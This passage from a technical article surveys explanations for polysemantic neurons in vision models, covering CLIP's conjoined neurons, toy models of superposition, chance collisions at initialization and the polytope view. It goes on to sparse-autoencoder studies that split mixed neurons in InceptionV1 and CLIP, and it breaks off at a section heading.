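The team warned that the links could be coincidences, since each concept has many facets and any two concepts might happen to overlap. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two concepts have five facets each, which makes 25 pairs, and a person would notice a superficial resemblance in 2% of unrelated pairs. The chance of finding at least one accidental link is then 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%. If 18% of the layer is polysemantic, the team had about 460 neurons in which to look for examples and published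 only three.

Researchers could test this by listing the concepts in a random sample of polysemantic neurons, shuffling them into new pairs, and asking people who don't know which pairs are real to look for links. If people found links about as often in the shuffled pairs as in the real ones, the real links would need no explanation. The team reported no such test. The Philadelphia neuron is the hardest to dismiss as coincidence, because it combines three concepts whose names begin with the same four letters, while the overlap between "Christmas" and "ass" is weak.

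### Three possible explanations

Goh and colleagues suggested three possible reasons for the links, assuming they are real, but tested none. The shared facet could be a leftover from early in training, when the network couldn't yet distinguish the two concepts in that facet. The two concepts could still be hard to tell apart in some inputs, such as words in very large type. Or conjoined neurons could be a more efficient way to pack concepts, as in the superposition hypothesis.

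If conjoined neurons are left over from an earlier stage of training, copies of the network saved during training should show how they formed. In an early copy, a neuron would respond to any word beginning with "Phil", and in later copies it would also respond to pictures associated with the places and people those words name. Combining these subjects in one neuron would serve no purpose, so a network of the same width that represented Philadelphia and the Philippines with separate neurons should perform equally well.

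Later work complicates the timing. Park, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*, trained CLIP models of another architecture and tested them throughout training. The models learned to match an image of a written caption to the caption itself quite suddenly, and only after about 200 million samples. By then they could classify roughly 40% of ImageNet photographs correctly. If RN50-x4 learned in the same order, it could recognize many things before it could read well, so a confusion over spelling would have arisen among concepts that already had visual features. But matching a whole caption is a demanding test, and a network might confuse words that start with "Phil" long before it can pass. The explanation could still be right if "early" means early in learning to read.

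If conjoined neurons instead arise because some inputs are still hard to tell apart, they should respond most reliably to ambiguous inputs and become rarer as image resolution increases. For example, a word in very large type may not fit in the picture, and if only "PHIL" is visible, it makes sense for a neuron to respond to all the possibilities. CLIP can probably distinguish the names when they are clearly legible. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (2022) found that CLIP's image network can match pictures of nonsense strings to the right strings, although it had most likely never seen them. This suggests that it recognizes spelling somewhat separately from meaning.

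*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) measured how much the active neurons in language models overlap when the same word has different meanings, such as a river bank and a financial bank, and when different words have the same meaning. The shared word produced more overlap than the shared meaning in all nine models tested. The paper argues that many apparently polysemantic neurons respond to the form of a word before the model has processed its meaning. CLIP's conjoined neurons might likewise respond to strings of letters that the network hasn't finished processing.

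The parallel is limited, because the words in their study were identical, while "actor" and "velociraptor" only look similar. The effect of word form also weakened in GPT-2's later layers, and the conjoined neurons are at the end of CLIP's convolutional layers. Most importantly, ambiguous text can't explain why a neuron would respond to pictures that nobody could confuse. If the actor/velociraptor neuron fires for both photographs of actors and drawings of dinosaurs, there must be another explanation.

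The superposition hypothesis can explain this, since concepts that rarely appear together can share a neuron with little interference. It predicts that other neurons in the layer let CLIP separate the concepts, that a wider network trained on the same data would have fewer conjoined neurons, and that splitting these neurons in a network of the same width would make the network worse at something else. However, it doesn't obviously predict the links in spelling. Any two concepts that seldom appear together could share a neuron, and similar names make a pair harder to separate when the input is text. Superposition would favor linked concepts only if sharing a facet saved capacity, perhaps because a single detector for "Phil" could serve all three names.

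The explanations are also compatible. An early confusion in training could determine which concepts share a neuron, such as actors and velociraptors, and a shortage of neurons could then keep them together, as the superposition hypothesis proposes. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need copies of the network saved during training and networks of several widths, not just the finished network that the team studied.

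### Jealousy and other concepts without a neuron

CLIP can represent many things that have no neuron of their own. It represents the vast majority of the people it recognizes with combinations of neurons, often related ones. For instance, the Trump neuron helps represent Mike Pence. Which people get their own neuron is partly random, although it seems to depend on how prominent they are in the training data. Trump was the only person for whom the team found a neuron in every CLIP model.

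Emotions show how the combinations work. CLIP has dozens of emotion neurons, but English has many more words for emotions. If we ignore where things are in the picture and the lengths of the vectors, the match between a picture and a caption is approximately

score = hᵀWt

where h is the list of the 2,560 neurons' outputs, t is the caption's vector and W is a matrix of learned weights. For a fixed caption, Wt is a list with one weight per neuron, which shows what CLIP looks for in a picture that would fit the caption.

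The team calculated these weights for captions such as "i am feeling jealous", using a standard list of emotion words. They then used sparse regression to find the few neurons that best distinguish each emotion from the others on the list. The results read like equations:

- jealous = success + grumpy
- bored = relaxed + grumpy
- surprised = celebration + shock
- intimate = soft smile + heart − sick

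To check the equations, the team fed CLIP a blank image and artificially raised the activation of the top neuron in each one. The score for the corresponding emotion word went up, as predicted. The equations are simplified, though, because the team removed neurons that respond to pairs of letters by hand, and the regression picks out what distinguishes jealousy from other emotions rather than everything CLIP associates with it.

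CLIP represents jealousy with several neurons and represents more emotions than it has emotion neurons, but this isn't enough to show superposition. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) distinguishes superposition from composition, in which a network represents something as a combination of several features that are really present. For example, four colors and four shapes make 16 colored shapes. With one neuron per color and one per shape, eight neurons can represent all 16 combinations, and a red square activates the neurons for "red" and "square". Each neuron still has one meaning, and the layer represents only eight features.

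Four on-off neurons could also use superposition to give each of the 16 shapes its own pattern, in which case each neuron would respond to an unrelated assortment of objects. According to Olah, superposition and composition compete, since superposition needs features that rarely occur together, whereas composition is useful because its features can occur in any combination.

The emotion equations look more like composition. If jealousy is success plus grumpiness, a picture that activates the "jealous" direction should contain signs of both, and each neuron is responding to something that is really there. In the invented layer that stored a car feature in four dog neurons, a car activated all four neurons even though no dog was present. CLIP could be tested similarly with pictures of jealous people that contain no trophies or scowls. If the success and grumpy neurons still fired, they would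 be storing a separate feature. The equations aren't enough to decide between these explanations, because they come from captions, not from the neurons' responses to pictures of emotions.

Some of the combinations make less sense as composition. "Pressured" includes a neuron for Asian culture, and "embarrassed" includes one for the years 2000 to 2012, even though a picture of an embarrassed person could come from any year. These weights probably reflect associations in the training data, such as people writing embarrassed captions for old photographs, and CLIP may not have a separate feature for embarrassment.

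OpenAI's post accompanying the article described a better candidate for superposition, a concept that CLIP recognizes but that has neither its own neuron nor a sensible combination of neurons. CLIP could often tell that photographs the researchers had taken showed San Francisco, and sometimes even which neighborhood. Yet they couldn't find a San Francisco neuron, and the concept didn't seem to break down into parts like "California" and "city". They suspected that CLIP stores it as a direction or in some more complex form.

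Olah had asked about this kind of hidden feature in June 2020, but the evidence for it is anecdotal. As with the car circuit, even a confirmed San Francisco direction would only be evidence that the model spreads a feature across several neurons. To show that the layer packs in more features than it has neurons, researchers would also need to find more than 2,560 features in it.

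## Rival explanations and controlled tests since 2022

Neither the car circuit nor CLIP's mixed neurons showed that a layer holds more features than it has neurons. Since 2022, researchers have studied the question in small networks trained on artificial data, where they choose the features and can count them. They have also proposed several ways training could produce polysemantic neurons even in a layer with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

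### Mixed neurons and packed layers

A layer can have polysemantic neurons without superposition if its features are merely rotated relative to its neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons, A and B, and represents two features, cats and cars:

A = 0.8 · cat − 0.6 · car

B = 0.6 · cat + 0.8 · car

Neurons A and B each depend on both the cat and car features, so both are polysemantic. But the layer represents no more features than it has neurons, and both features can be recovered exactly, since 0.8A + 0.6B gives cat and 0.8B − 0.6A gives car. The two feature directions are perpendicular, so rotating the axes would produce two neurons that each respond to one feature. The Alignment Forum post that distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition lists this as one of three ways to get polysemantic neurons without superposition. The others are features that don't correspond to directions and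 codes that memorize data.

Now suppose the two neurons also have to represent dogs:

A = cat + car

B = dog + car

The next layer can detect cats with ReLU(A − B), dogs with ReLU(B − A) and cars with ReLU(A + B − 1). All three formulas are exact when only one of the three is present. A cat and a dog together give A = 1 and B = 1, which the next layer detects as a car. Representing three features in two dimensions this way is superposition, and no rotation can remove it because two axes can't line up with three directions.

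Superposition, by contrast, always makes some neurons polysemantic. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) derives this from the pigeonhole principle. The only exception is when individual axes have no special role, as in word embeddings, and Elhage and colleagues usually don't call such axes neurons.

Shi and colleagues define features as being in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover each of them with little error. This definition doesn't require more features than neurons, so the car circuit would qualify if later layers can recover both cars and dogs. But the 2020 claim that mixing saves neurons requires a layer to hold more than one recoverable feature per dimension. Shi and colleagues measure this number separately and call it the layer's packing degree. It is 1.5 in the example with cats, dogs and cars, provided the three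 rarely occur together.

### The 2022 toy model

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features and rebuild it. Each input x is a list of n invented features. Each feature is 0 with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list to m numbers, h = Wx, and the network then rebuilds it:

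x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training minimizes the squared error for each feature, weighted by its importance. The columns of W are the feature directions, so after training, the team could see which features the network had kept and which overlapped.

In one experiment, the network compressed 20 features into 5 numbers, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always present, the network kept only the five most important. As features became rarer, it kept more than five, and their directions overlapped, starting with the less important features. A version without the final ReLU never kept more than five, however rare the features were.

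A simpler case, which Shi and colleagues work through, shows why. Two features have to share one number, and each is independently present, with value 1, with probability p. The network stores h = f₁ − f₂ and reads the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). This fails only when both are present, because h is then 0 and the network misses both, so the expected squared error is 2p². If the network instead stores the first feature and always guesses 0 for the second, the error is p. Sharing is better whenever p is below ½. At p = 0.05, the errors are 0.005 and 0.05. (If the network guesses the second feature's average instead of 0, its error is p(1 − p), and sharing is better only when p is below ⅓.)

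The result doesn't depend on this exact model. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) analyzed a related model with a quadratic activation. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, that model's optimal solution lets features share dimensions only if their kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. Kurtosis is high when most of a feature's variation comes from rare, extreme values. A feature that is either on or off meets this condition if it is on less than about 21% of the time or more than about 79%.

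These models support the 2020 argument's claim that packing features together is useful when they rarely occur together. They also explain how a layer can have both pure and polysemantic neurons, since the most important features get a dimension of their own. Elhage and colleagues noted that InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers. This pattern fits their models if later-layer features like car fronts are rarer than edges, which seems likely.

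The toy model provides no direct evidence about InceptionV1. Its features are invented and mostly independent. It is trained only to reconstruct them, whereas a classifier like InceptionV1 can discard whatever it doesn't need. Elhage and colleagues wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

A classifier also has to compute new features from old ones, which is harder than storing them. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with fewer hidden neurons than features to output the absolute value of each feature, and it learned to share neurons among features. But Shi and colleagues describe another computing task in which a small network shared neurons only when it was trained on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. InceptionV1 was trained on neither kind of error. Shi and colleagues also report that, for certain families of logical tasks, a network of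 fixed depth and precision with m neurons per layer can compute at most on the order of m²/log m outputs, far fewer than the exponential number of directions that fit in a layer. The footnote in *Zoom In* about almost orthogonal vectors therefore probably overstates how many features a layer can use.

### Features that don't line up with neurons

Even if a layer has room for every feature, the features may be spread over several neurons because training never aligned them with individual neurons. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this explanation for a ResNet-50 neuron that responds to both lipstick and wild boars. In a purely linear network, rotating a layer's axes and undoing the rotation in the next layer's weights doesn't change the output. Activation functions break this symmetry, but the paper argues that they only partly push features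 toward single neurons.

This explanation fits the ResNet-50 neuron better than it fits 4e:55. The ResNet-50 neuron is in the second-to-last layer, and the linear classifier after it can undo any rotation, but mixed4d and mixed4e have ReLU layers on both sides. Bau and colleagues also found that a random rotation in AlexNet reduced the number of concepts with a detector by 80%, so the axes that training produces aren't arbitrary.

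ReLU also rules out an exact rotation like the one in the example, because it would turn neuron A's output of −0.6 for a car into 0. Without negative outputs, directions that share a neuron always overlap, so the car and dog features can interfere if a car raises the outputs of dog neurons in mixed4d, as the weights suggest. The car circuit therefore can't be a harmless rotation, but it could be a case of poor alignment.

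The forum post suggests why training might leave features poorly aligned. If two features rarely occur together, mixing them rarely causes an error, so training puts little pressure on the network to separate them, and random noise or regularization can matter more. The post describes tests of this on small networks trained to compute absolute values or logical ANDs, with enough neurons for a perfect solution using pure neurons. With many training settings, the networks got stuck in imperfect solutions. Much wider networks reached zero error, but their neurons were still polysemantic.

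This weakens the 2020 argument, which relied on cars and dogs rarely appearing together. Rarity reduces the harm from both packing and accidental mixing, so it isn't evidence for one explanation over the other. The same is true of cats and cars in 4e:55. We could tell which explanation is right only by counting the features in each layer.

A network may also mix features because its computation requires the mixture. For example, it can multiply two numbers using the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. Neurons that approximate the two squares respond to both x and y, even though there are only two features to represent. This could explain some neurons that look polysemantic, but it is hard to see how combining cats and cars would help an ImageNet classifier.

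### Collisions at initialization

*Incidental polysemanticity* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2023) showed that chance can put two features on one neuron even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. A network's weights are random before training, so some neuron is slightly better than the others at detecting a given feature. Training then strengthens that neuron's advantage. If the same neuron starts out best at detecting both dogs and airplanes, it may end up representing both.

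Their model resembles the 2022 one, with three changes. The layer has at least as many neurons as features (m ≥ n), each input contains exactly one feature, and training adds a penalty λ on the absolute size of the weights. Let wᵢₖ be the weight between feature i and neuron k, and let Lᵢ be the length of feature i's list of weights. Leaving out constant factors and interference from other features, the weight changes at the rate:

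change in |wᵢₖ| = (1 − Lᵢ²) · |wᵢₖ| − λ

The first term is proportional to the weight, but the penalty is the same for every weight, so large weights grow and small ones shrink. For example, if 1 − Lᵢ² is 0.1 and λ is 0.02, a weight of 0.3 grows at a rate of 0.01 and a weight of 0.1 shrinks at the same rate. Eventually each feature has just one neuron, usually the one that started with the largest weight.

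The expected number of polysemantic neurons follows from a short count:

1. Any two features have the same best neuron at the start with probability 1/m.
2. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so about n²/2m pairs collide.
3. In half of these collisions, the two weights have the same sign. The features then interfere, and the one with the larger weight drives the other off the neuron.
4. In the other half, one feature pushes the neuron to +1 and the other pushes it to −1. The ReLU at the output can tell these apart, so training has no reason to separate the features. This leaves about n²/4m polysemantic neurons.

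The team trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the results fit the formula fairly well. The formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in the narrowest network and 4 in the widest, which has 16 times as many neurons as features.

The formula predicts that a quarter of neurons will be polysemantic when a layer has as many features as neurons. At about 0.85 features per neuron, it predicts 18%, the share Goh and colleagues found in CLIP. Chance could therefore explain the share in CLIP, if the formula applies to real networks.

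There are two reasons to doubt that it does. The first is that no two features ever occur together in the training data. One commenter on the post predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes occurred together. The team agreed that the result depended on this assumption, but considered it fairly realistic because most unrelated features rarely occur together.

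The second problem is more serious for vision models. A collision survives only if the neuron outputs +1 for one feature and −1 for the other, which is possible in the model because its hidden layer has no ReLU. Neurons in InceptionV1 can't output negative numbers, and 4e:55 responds positively to both cats and cars, which is the kind of collision that training breaks up in the model. A similar process might work in a ReLU layer if other neurons helped to tell the features apart, but this derivation doesn't cover that case.

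The car circuit fits the model even less well, because the model gives each feature a single neuron, whereas Olah and colleagues found the car feature spread over several. Chance collisions could explain why a neuron responds to two features, but not why a network would spread a feature that already had its own neuron across others.

In a 2024 workshop paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues reported that noise in the neurons can have the same effect as the penalty. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, lists a related hypothesis about dropout, a training method that randomly switches neurons off. A network may compensate by storing each feature redundantly across several neurons, which makes neurons polysemantic. Dropout would explain this spreading better than chance collisions do. However, the original GoogLeNet design used dropout only right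 before its classifiers, not inside the mixed layers, so dropout is a weak explanation for the car circuit.

### Regions instead of directions

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), Black, Sharkey and colleagues at the AI safety company Conjecture argued instead that directions are the wrong unit for describing a network, so it isn't surprising that a direction can have several meanings.

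Each ReLU neuron is either on or off for a given input. Two neurons therefore divide the possible inputs into up to four regions, and more neurons divide them into many more. Each region, called a polytope, has a code of ones and zeros recording which neurons are on. Within one polytope, the network acts as a single linear function. The codes of nearby polytopes usually differ for only a few neurons, so the network transforms their inputs similarly. Black and colleagues proposed that a feature is a group of neighboring polytopes.

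Their main evidence against the idea that directions carry meaning came from scaling a layer's outputs. If the direction of the output vector determines the meaning and its length only the strength, multiplying all the outputs by the same positive number should leave the meaning unchanged. When they did this in InceptionV1, the predicted class changed, for example from cougar to cheetah.

They then tested three predictions:

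- Small regions of activation space should have one meaning even where neurons have several. When they grouped similar activations in InceptionV1 and GPT-2, most groups seemed to have a single theme.
- Boundaries between polytopes should be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. In InceptionV1 the difference was small but statistically clear, grew in later layers, and was absent in an untrained network.
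- A scaled activation should change class where boundaries are dense. This was only partly true, because many changes happened where boundaries were sparse.

The first result is weak evidence, because activations that are close together usually come from similar images, whatever explains polysemantic neurons. The team also found that directions produced by a standard method for summarizing activations were largely monosemantic in both networks, so directions carry meaning even where single neurons don't. Their version of InceptionV1 used batch normalization, which the original did not. Zhou and colleagues had found that batch normalization makes neurons less interpretable, so neurons in this version may be polysemantic for partly different reasons than 4e:55 is.

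The polytope view accurately describes 4e:55 as a neuron that is on in one region for cats and in another for cars, but it doesn't explain why both regions activate the same neuron. It is also compatible with superposition, because a packed layer needs ReLU to remove interference and each ReLU creates a boundary between regions. The two views differ mainly in whether researchers should look for directions that mean the same thing everywhere or meanings that hold only locally. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) adopts the local view for language models and reads its units separately for each input.

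### One concept or two

All of these explanations assume that cats and cars are different features to the network. One commenter in a forum discussion of the superposition hypothesis questioned this, arguing that if a network uses one neuron for dog heads and car fronts because they never appear together in training, then it treats them as the same thing. On this view, the neuron looks polysemantic only because people divide the world differently, and the network would fail on images that contained both.

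Another commenter replied that a network can still distinguish two features that share a neuron, as long as it can recover each of them later. In the layer with cats, dogs and cars, an output of 1 from neuron A could mean a cat or a car. Neuron B distinguishes them because it outputs 0 for a cat and 1 for a car. The objection therefore holds only when A is considered alone. Black and colleagues give a similar example, in which one neuron responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces and another to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. When both fire, a later neuron can use the combination to detect a car.

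InceptionV1's architecture strengthens the reply for 4e:55. Everything that reaches the final classifier passes through mixed4e, the layer that contains this neuron. The network has separate classes for cats and cars, so to the extent that it classifies them correctly, the outputs of mixed4e must differ between them. The layer as a whole therefore can't represent cats and cars as one concept, even if 4e:55 responds to them identically.

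The objection is harder to dismiss for features that have no class of their own. A person who knew little physics might notice that a direction tracking entropy rises both when a system gets warmer and when two gases mix, and conclude that it has two unrelated meanings. If later layers use the mixed signal as it is, as they do in the dog-head circuit, it probably represents a single unfamiliar concept.

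### How much each cause contributes

Recent work has added more possible causes without establishing which matter most. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) suggests that language models also mix meanings because they split words into fragments that appear in many contexts. That explanation can't apply to an image classifier. The paper also reports that in GPT-2, more than 60% of the neurons most active for one class of movie reviews, positive or negative, were also among the most active for the other. But positive and negative reviews have a lot in common, so this overlap doesn't show that the neurons respond to unrelated things.

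Sparse autoencoders are meant to resolve polysemanticity in networks, but they can also create it. According to *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026), their units become polysemantic when features often occur together, whereas superposition is more likely when features rarely occur together.

Shi and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that nobody had measured how much each explanation contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model. One way to start would be to train the same network at several widths. Doubling the number of neurons should halve the number of chance collisions, so the share of polysemantic neurons would fall to about a quarter of what it was. If packing is the cause, the share should stay about the same, because Elhage and colleagues found that when far more features were available than their toy model could hold, doubling its dimensions doubled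 the number of features it learned. A constant share would count against chance collisions, but it wouldn't rule out poor alignment, because the forum post's wider networks also remained polysemantic. Separating poor alignment from packing would still require counting the features.

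## Separating the mixed neurons of vision models, 2024 to 2026

To count the features in a layer, researchers must first find their directions. In 2020, Olah and colleagues suggested "unfolding" a network into pure features but offered no method. Since 2023, the usual method has been the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Researchers first used it widely on language models, and in 2024 they began using it on vision models, including InceptionV1.

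### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be the list of a layer's n outputs at one position in the image. The autoencoder approximates it as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ

where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a direction, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that direction is active. Researchers call the set of directions a dictionary, and it usually contains several times as many directions as the layer has neurons. In the basic version, each fᵢ(x) is the output of an ordinary ReLU neuron that reads x. Training adjusts the weights to minimize

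|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

where x̂ is the approximation. The first term is the error, and the second is a penalty that keeps most of the activations at zero. Here every direction has length 1, since otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by pairing long directions with tiny activations.

The penalty makes extra directions useful. In the earlier example, two neurons represent three features, with A = cat + car and B = dog + car. A car gives the outputs (1, 1). The autoencoder can rebuild this exactly as one cat plus one dog, with activations that add up to 2, or as a single car direction, (0.71, 0.71), with an activation of 1.41. The penalty is smaller for the car direction. If the picture contained a cat and a dog instead, the car answer would be wrong, as it would be if the network's next layer gave it.

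The penalty also makes every feature come out slightly too weak and removes the weakest ones. If a single direction is present with strength a, the best activation is a − λ/2, or 0 if a is less than λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 becomes 0.9 and a feature of strength 0.1 becomes 0.

Sparse autoencoders make the idea of unfolding testable because they produce directions without anyone naming the features in advance. If the superposition hypothesis is right, polysemantic neurons should split into directions with one meaning each. Some directions should also represent features that no neuron represents, including the "hidden features" Olah asked about in 2020. But the researcher chooses how many directions the dictionary contains, so its size isn't a count of the layer's features.

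### The gaps between curve detectors

The curve detectors of mixed3b were a natural place to start. In 2020, the OpenAI team tested them on drawn curves and found two large gaps and some smaller ones in the range of orientations they covered. The team thought that "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two different orientations, helped fill these gaps. If so, the network stored information about the missing orientations in mixed neurons.

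Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the five early layers that the OpenAI team had surveyed. The dictionaries were twice the size of the layer for conv2d0, four times for conv2d1 and conv2d2, and eight times for mixed3a and mixed3b. Gorton used only one branch of each of the last two layers. For mixed3b this was the 5×5 branch, whose 96 neurons would give a dictionary of 768 directions. Gorton trained on 5 billion activations, sampling ten positions per image and favoring those with large activations, because most positions show background and activate the network only weakly.

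Gorton also found that a widely used copy of InceptionV1 differed from the original in one type of layer, which significantly changed the copy's behavior. Gorton corrected the difference, so the results apply to the network that the OpenAI team studied.

Gorton repeated the test with drawn curves on the new directions. Some closely matched the known curve neurons, while others responded to orientations in several of the gaps. For other features, Gorton looked at photographs from ten levels of activation, not just the strongest. One direction in conv2d1 detected changes in brightness. The neuron that contributed most to it was conv2d1:44, which the 2020 survey couldn't categorize. The autoencoder split that neuron into detectors for brightness gradients in several orientations, color contrast and complex stripe-like patterns. It also split 3b:376, which detects boundaries with fur on one side,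 into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

### Splitting neuron 3b:359

The clearest example of a split is 3b:359, a double-curve neuron. It separated mainly into three directions, one for each of the two curves and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the double-curve direction's maximum activation fell and the two single-curve directions' maximum activations rose.

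A small invented example suggests why. Suppose 3b:359 responds to both curves, a second neuron responds only to the left curve, and a third responds only to the right curve. The neurons' outputs are (0.8, 0.6, 0) for a left curve and (0.8, 0, 0.6) for a right curve. A dictionary with these two directions can rebuild either curve's outputs with a single activation of 1. A dictionary with one direction per neuron, including the double-curve direction (1, 0, 0), needs activations of 0.8 and 0.6, totaling 1.4. Both dictionaries rebuild the outputs exactly, so only the penalty favors the first, and a weak penalty pushes training toward it only slightly.

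A stronger penalty doesn't always split a combined feature, though. If the two curves always occurred together, the outputs would be (1.6, 0.6, 0.6). One combined direction would then need an activation of about 1.8, compared with a total of 2 for two separate directions, so the penalty would favor the double curve. Gorton found that the stronger penalty separated the curves instead, which is some evidence that they are separate features. But there is no independent way to know which penalty is correct. Someone who had trained only the first autoencoder could have concluded that 3b:359 is partly a genuine detector of double curves.

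Gorton described the paper as a very early report. Gorton thought its examples seemed representative but didn't aim to defend this "in a systematic way". Gorton therefore didn't report what share of polysemantic neurons can be split, or how often the resulting directions are themselves mixed.

### Whether new curve detectors are new features

The additional curve detectors are good evidence that neurons alone give an incomplete picture of mixed3b, but they are less clearly evidence of packing, because orientation varies continuously. Suppose four neurons detect curves that open up, right, down and left, and a curve halfway between up and right activates the first two at 0.7 each. The direction (0.7, 0.7, 0, 0) detects the orientation in between, and other proportions detect other orientations. A dictionary could have a curve detector every 30 degrees or every 10 degrees, depending on its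 size, but in both cases the layer stores the curve's angle, which four neurons are enough to represent.

In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024), Gorton mentions evidence that the curve features do form such a continuous family, or manifold. The paper's method builds in symmetry by showing the network 32 versions of each image (16 rotations and their mirror images) and learning directions that predict the responses to all 32 from the response to the original. The method can then automatically match features that are rotated copies of each other.

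When Gorton applied the method to mixed3b, the features formed clusters that largely matched the families in the OpenAI team's 2020 survey and were more distinct than those from an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The clustering is useful because the team had grouped some of its neurons only for convenience. But Gorton judged the clusters from a two-dimensional map of the features, and such maps can exaggerate the gaps between groups. The method also recovered a difference between line features, which matched themselves after half a turn, and curve features, which did so only after a full turn.

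### The layers with the car circuit and 4e:55

The car circuit runs from mixed4b to mixed4d, and 4e:55 is one layer later. Studying one branch at a time would work poorly for finding the car feature, because its reported targets are in different branches. In an appendix added to the curve paper after its first version, Gorton reported that features also spread across branches more than expected. In an autoencoder trained on all of mixed3b, the feature most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had about 80% of its positive weight there, while others had almost none. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, so this weakens the curve results less than it weakens any general inventory of the layer.

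Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, covered whole layers from mixed4a to mixed4e. A k-sparse autoencoder keeps the k largest activations at each position and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. Bozoukov used k = 32 and dictionaries 16 times the size of the layer (8,192 directions for mixed4c), and trained each autoencoder on about a billion activations. Fixing k assumes that the same limit of 32 directions suits every patch, whether it contains five features or a hundred.

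Many of the features in the 5×5 branches concerned animals. In mixed4b they often responded to a particular pose or position, and in mixed4d and mixed4e to particular species. Bozoukov also traced one circuit by removing a feature's activation and finding what changed most in the next layer. Features for animals facing left and right in mixed4b led to an animal-face feature in mixed4c, which led to features for fluffy white dogs and dogs' legs in mixed4d. The first step resembles the OpenAI team's dog-head circuit, which also combines heads facing left and right, but the features here are learned directions. These are selected examples, and Bozoukov gave no overall measure of how many features were interpretable.

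Bozoukov doesn't mention the car neuron 4c:447, the dog neurons it connects to, or 4e:55. Gorton trained a preliminary autoencoder on mixed4e but reported only how its features were distributed among branches. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a decomposition of either the car circuit or 4e:55, the two main examples from 2020.

Researchers now have the tools to test the 2020 account. If it is right, an autoencoder trained on mixed4d should find a car direction that uses 4d:241, 4d:277 and 4d:417, and removing that direction should make the network worse at recognizing cars. The directions that contribute most to 4e:55 should include separate directions for cats and cars. If they instead included a direction for pairs of round, shiny objects, the old objection about eyes and headlights would look much stronger.

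*PURE* (2024) separates a polysemantic neuron's meanings according to the circuits that feed into it. It uses CLIP to evaluate the resulting feature visualizations and reports better results than methods based on neuron activations. This approach could suit 4e:55, since cats and cars should activate it through at least partly different neurons in mixed4d.

### Measured gains in CLIP

Most work on vision models has moved from InceptionV1 to transformers such as later versions of CLIP. An early example is hugofry's 2024 forum post *Towards Multimodal Interpretability*, which reported highly interpretable directions from a sparse autoencoder trained on a CLIP transformer with ImageNet photographs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the improvement.

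The monosemanticity score uses a separate vision model, DINOv2, to measure how similar the two images in every pair are. A unit's score is the average similarity, with each pair weighted by how strongly both images activate the unit. A unit that fires only for close-ups of koalas scores about 0.9, while one that fires for phones and rulers scores much lower.

The team compared the score with human judgment in 1,000 questions, each answered by three people. Participants saw the top 16 images for each of two units and chose the more focused set. They agreed with the score 79% of the time overall, 55.7% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

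In every layer tested, CLIP's best unit scored 0.01. The best unit of a sparse autoencoder with the same number of units scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and type of autoencoder. With 64 times as many units, the autoencoder's best unit scored 1.00. Averages would be more informative than these top scores, but with equal numbers of units, about 90% of the autoencoder's units scored higher than CLIP's.

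These numbers probably overstate the difference in meaning. The score rescales each unit's activations to run from 0 to 1. After rescaling, a unit might output 1 for 50 photographs of koalas, 0 for 50 other images and 0.5 for another 49,900. Pairs of koalas would then make up about 0.0004% of the total weight, so the score would be close to the average similarity of random images. If the unit instead output 0 for everything except the koalas, it would score high, even though its top 50 images would be the same. An autoencoder's units have an advantage on this score because they are designed to output 0 for most images.

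CLIP's own units are also a weak baseline for testing the 2020 claims. The team took them from the channels that carry information between layers and from the model's final output. No activation function such as ReLU acts on these channels one at a time, so there is less reason to expect each one to have its own meaning than with neurons in InceptionV1.

An autoencoder with no extra units gave most of the improvement, as one would expect from poor alignment. If a layer had as many features as neurons but didn't align them with the neurons, such an autoencoder could in principle separate them. The result is also compatible with packing, because a small autoencoder can learn some of the features and ignore the rest.

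The autoencoders left out much of the variation in CLIP's activations. At the team's standard setting of 20 active units per image, the autoencoder explained 66.8% of that variation. It explained 31.3% with one active unit and 74.9% with 50, but fewer active units gave higher monosemanticity scores. A network unfolded in this way would be easier to read partly because about a third of the variation in its activations was missing. The missing part could be noise, or it could contain features that the network uses.

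There was also some causal evidence. Pach and colleagues attached an autoencoder to the CLIP model inside LLaVA, which answers questions about images. Raising the activation of a unit for pencils turned a love poem into a text about pencils. As they lowered the units for knives or laptops, the model gradually stopped mentioning those objects when shown photographs that contained them. Later parts of the system therefore respond to the directions, although each direction may have more than one effect.

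### Do better scores mean clearer features?

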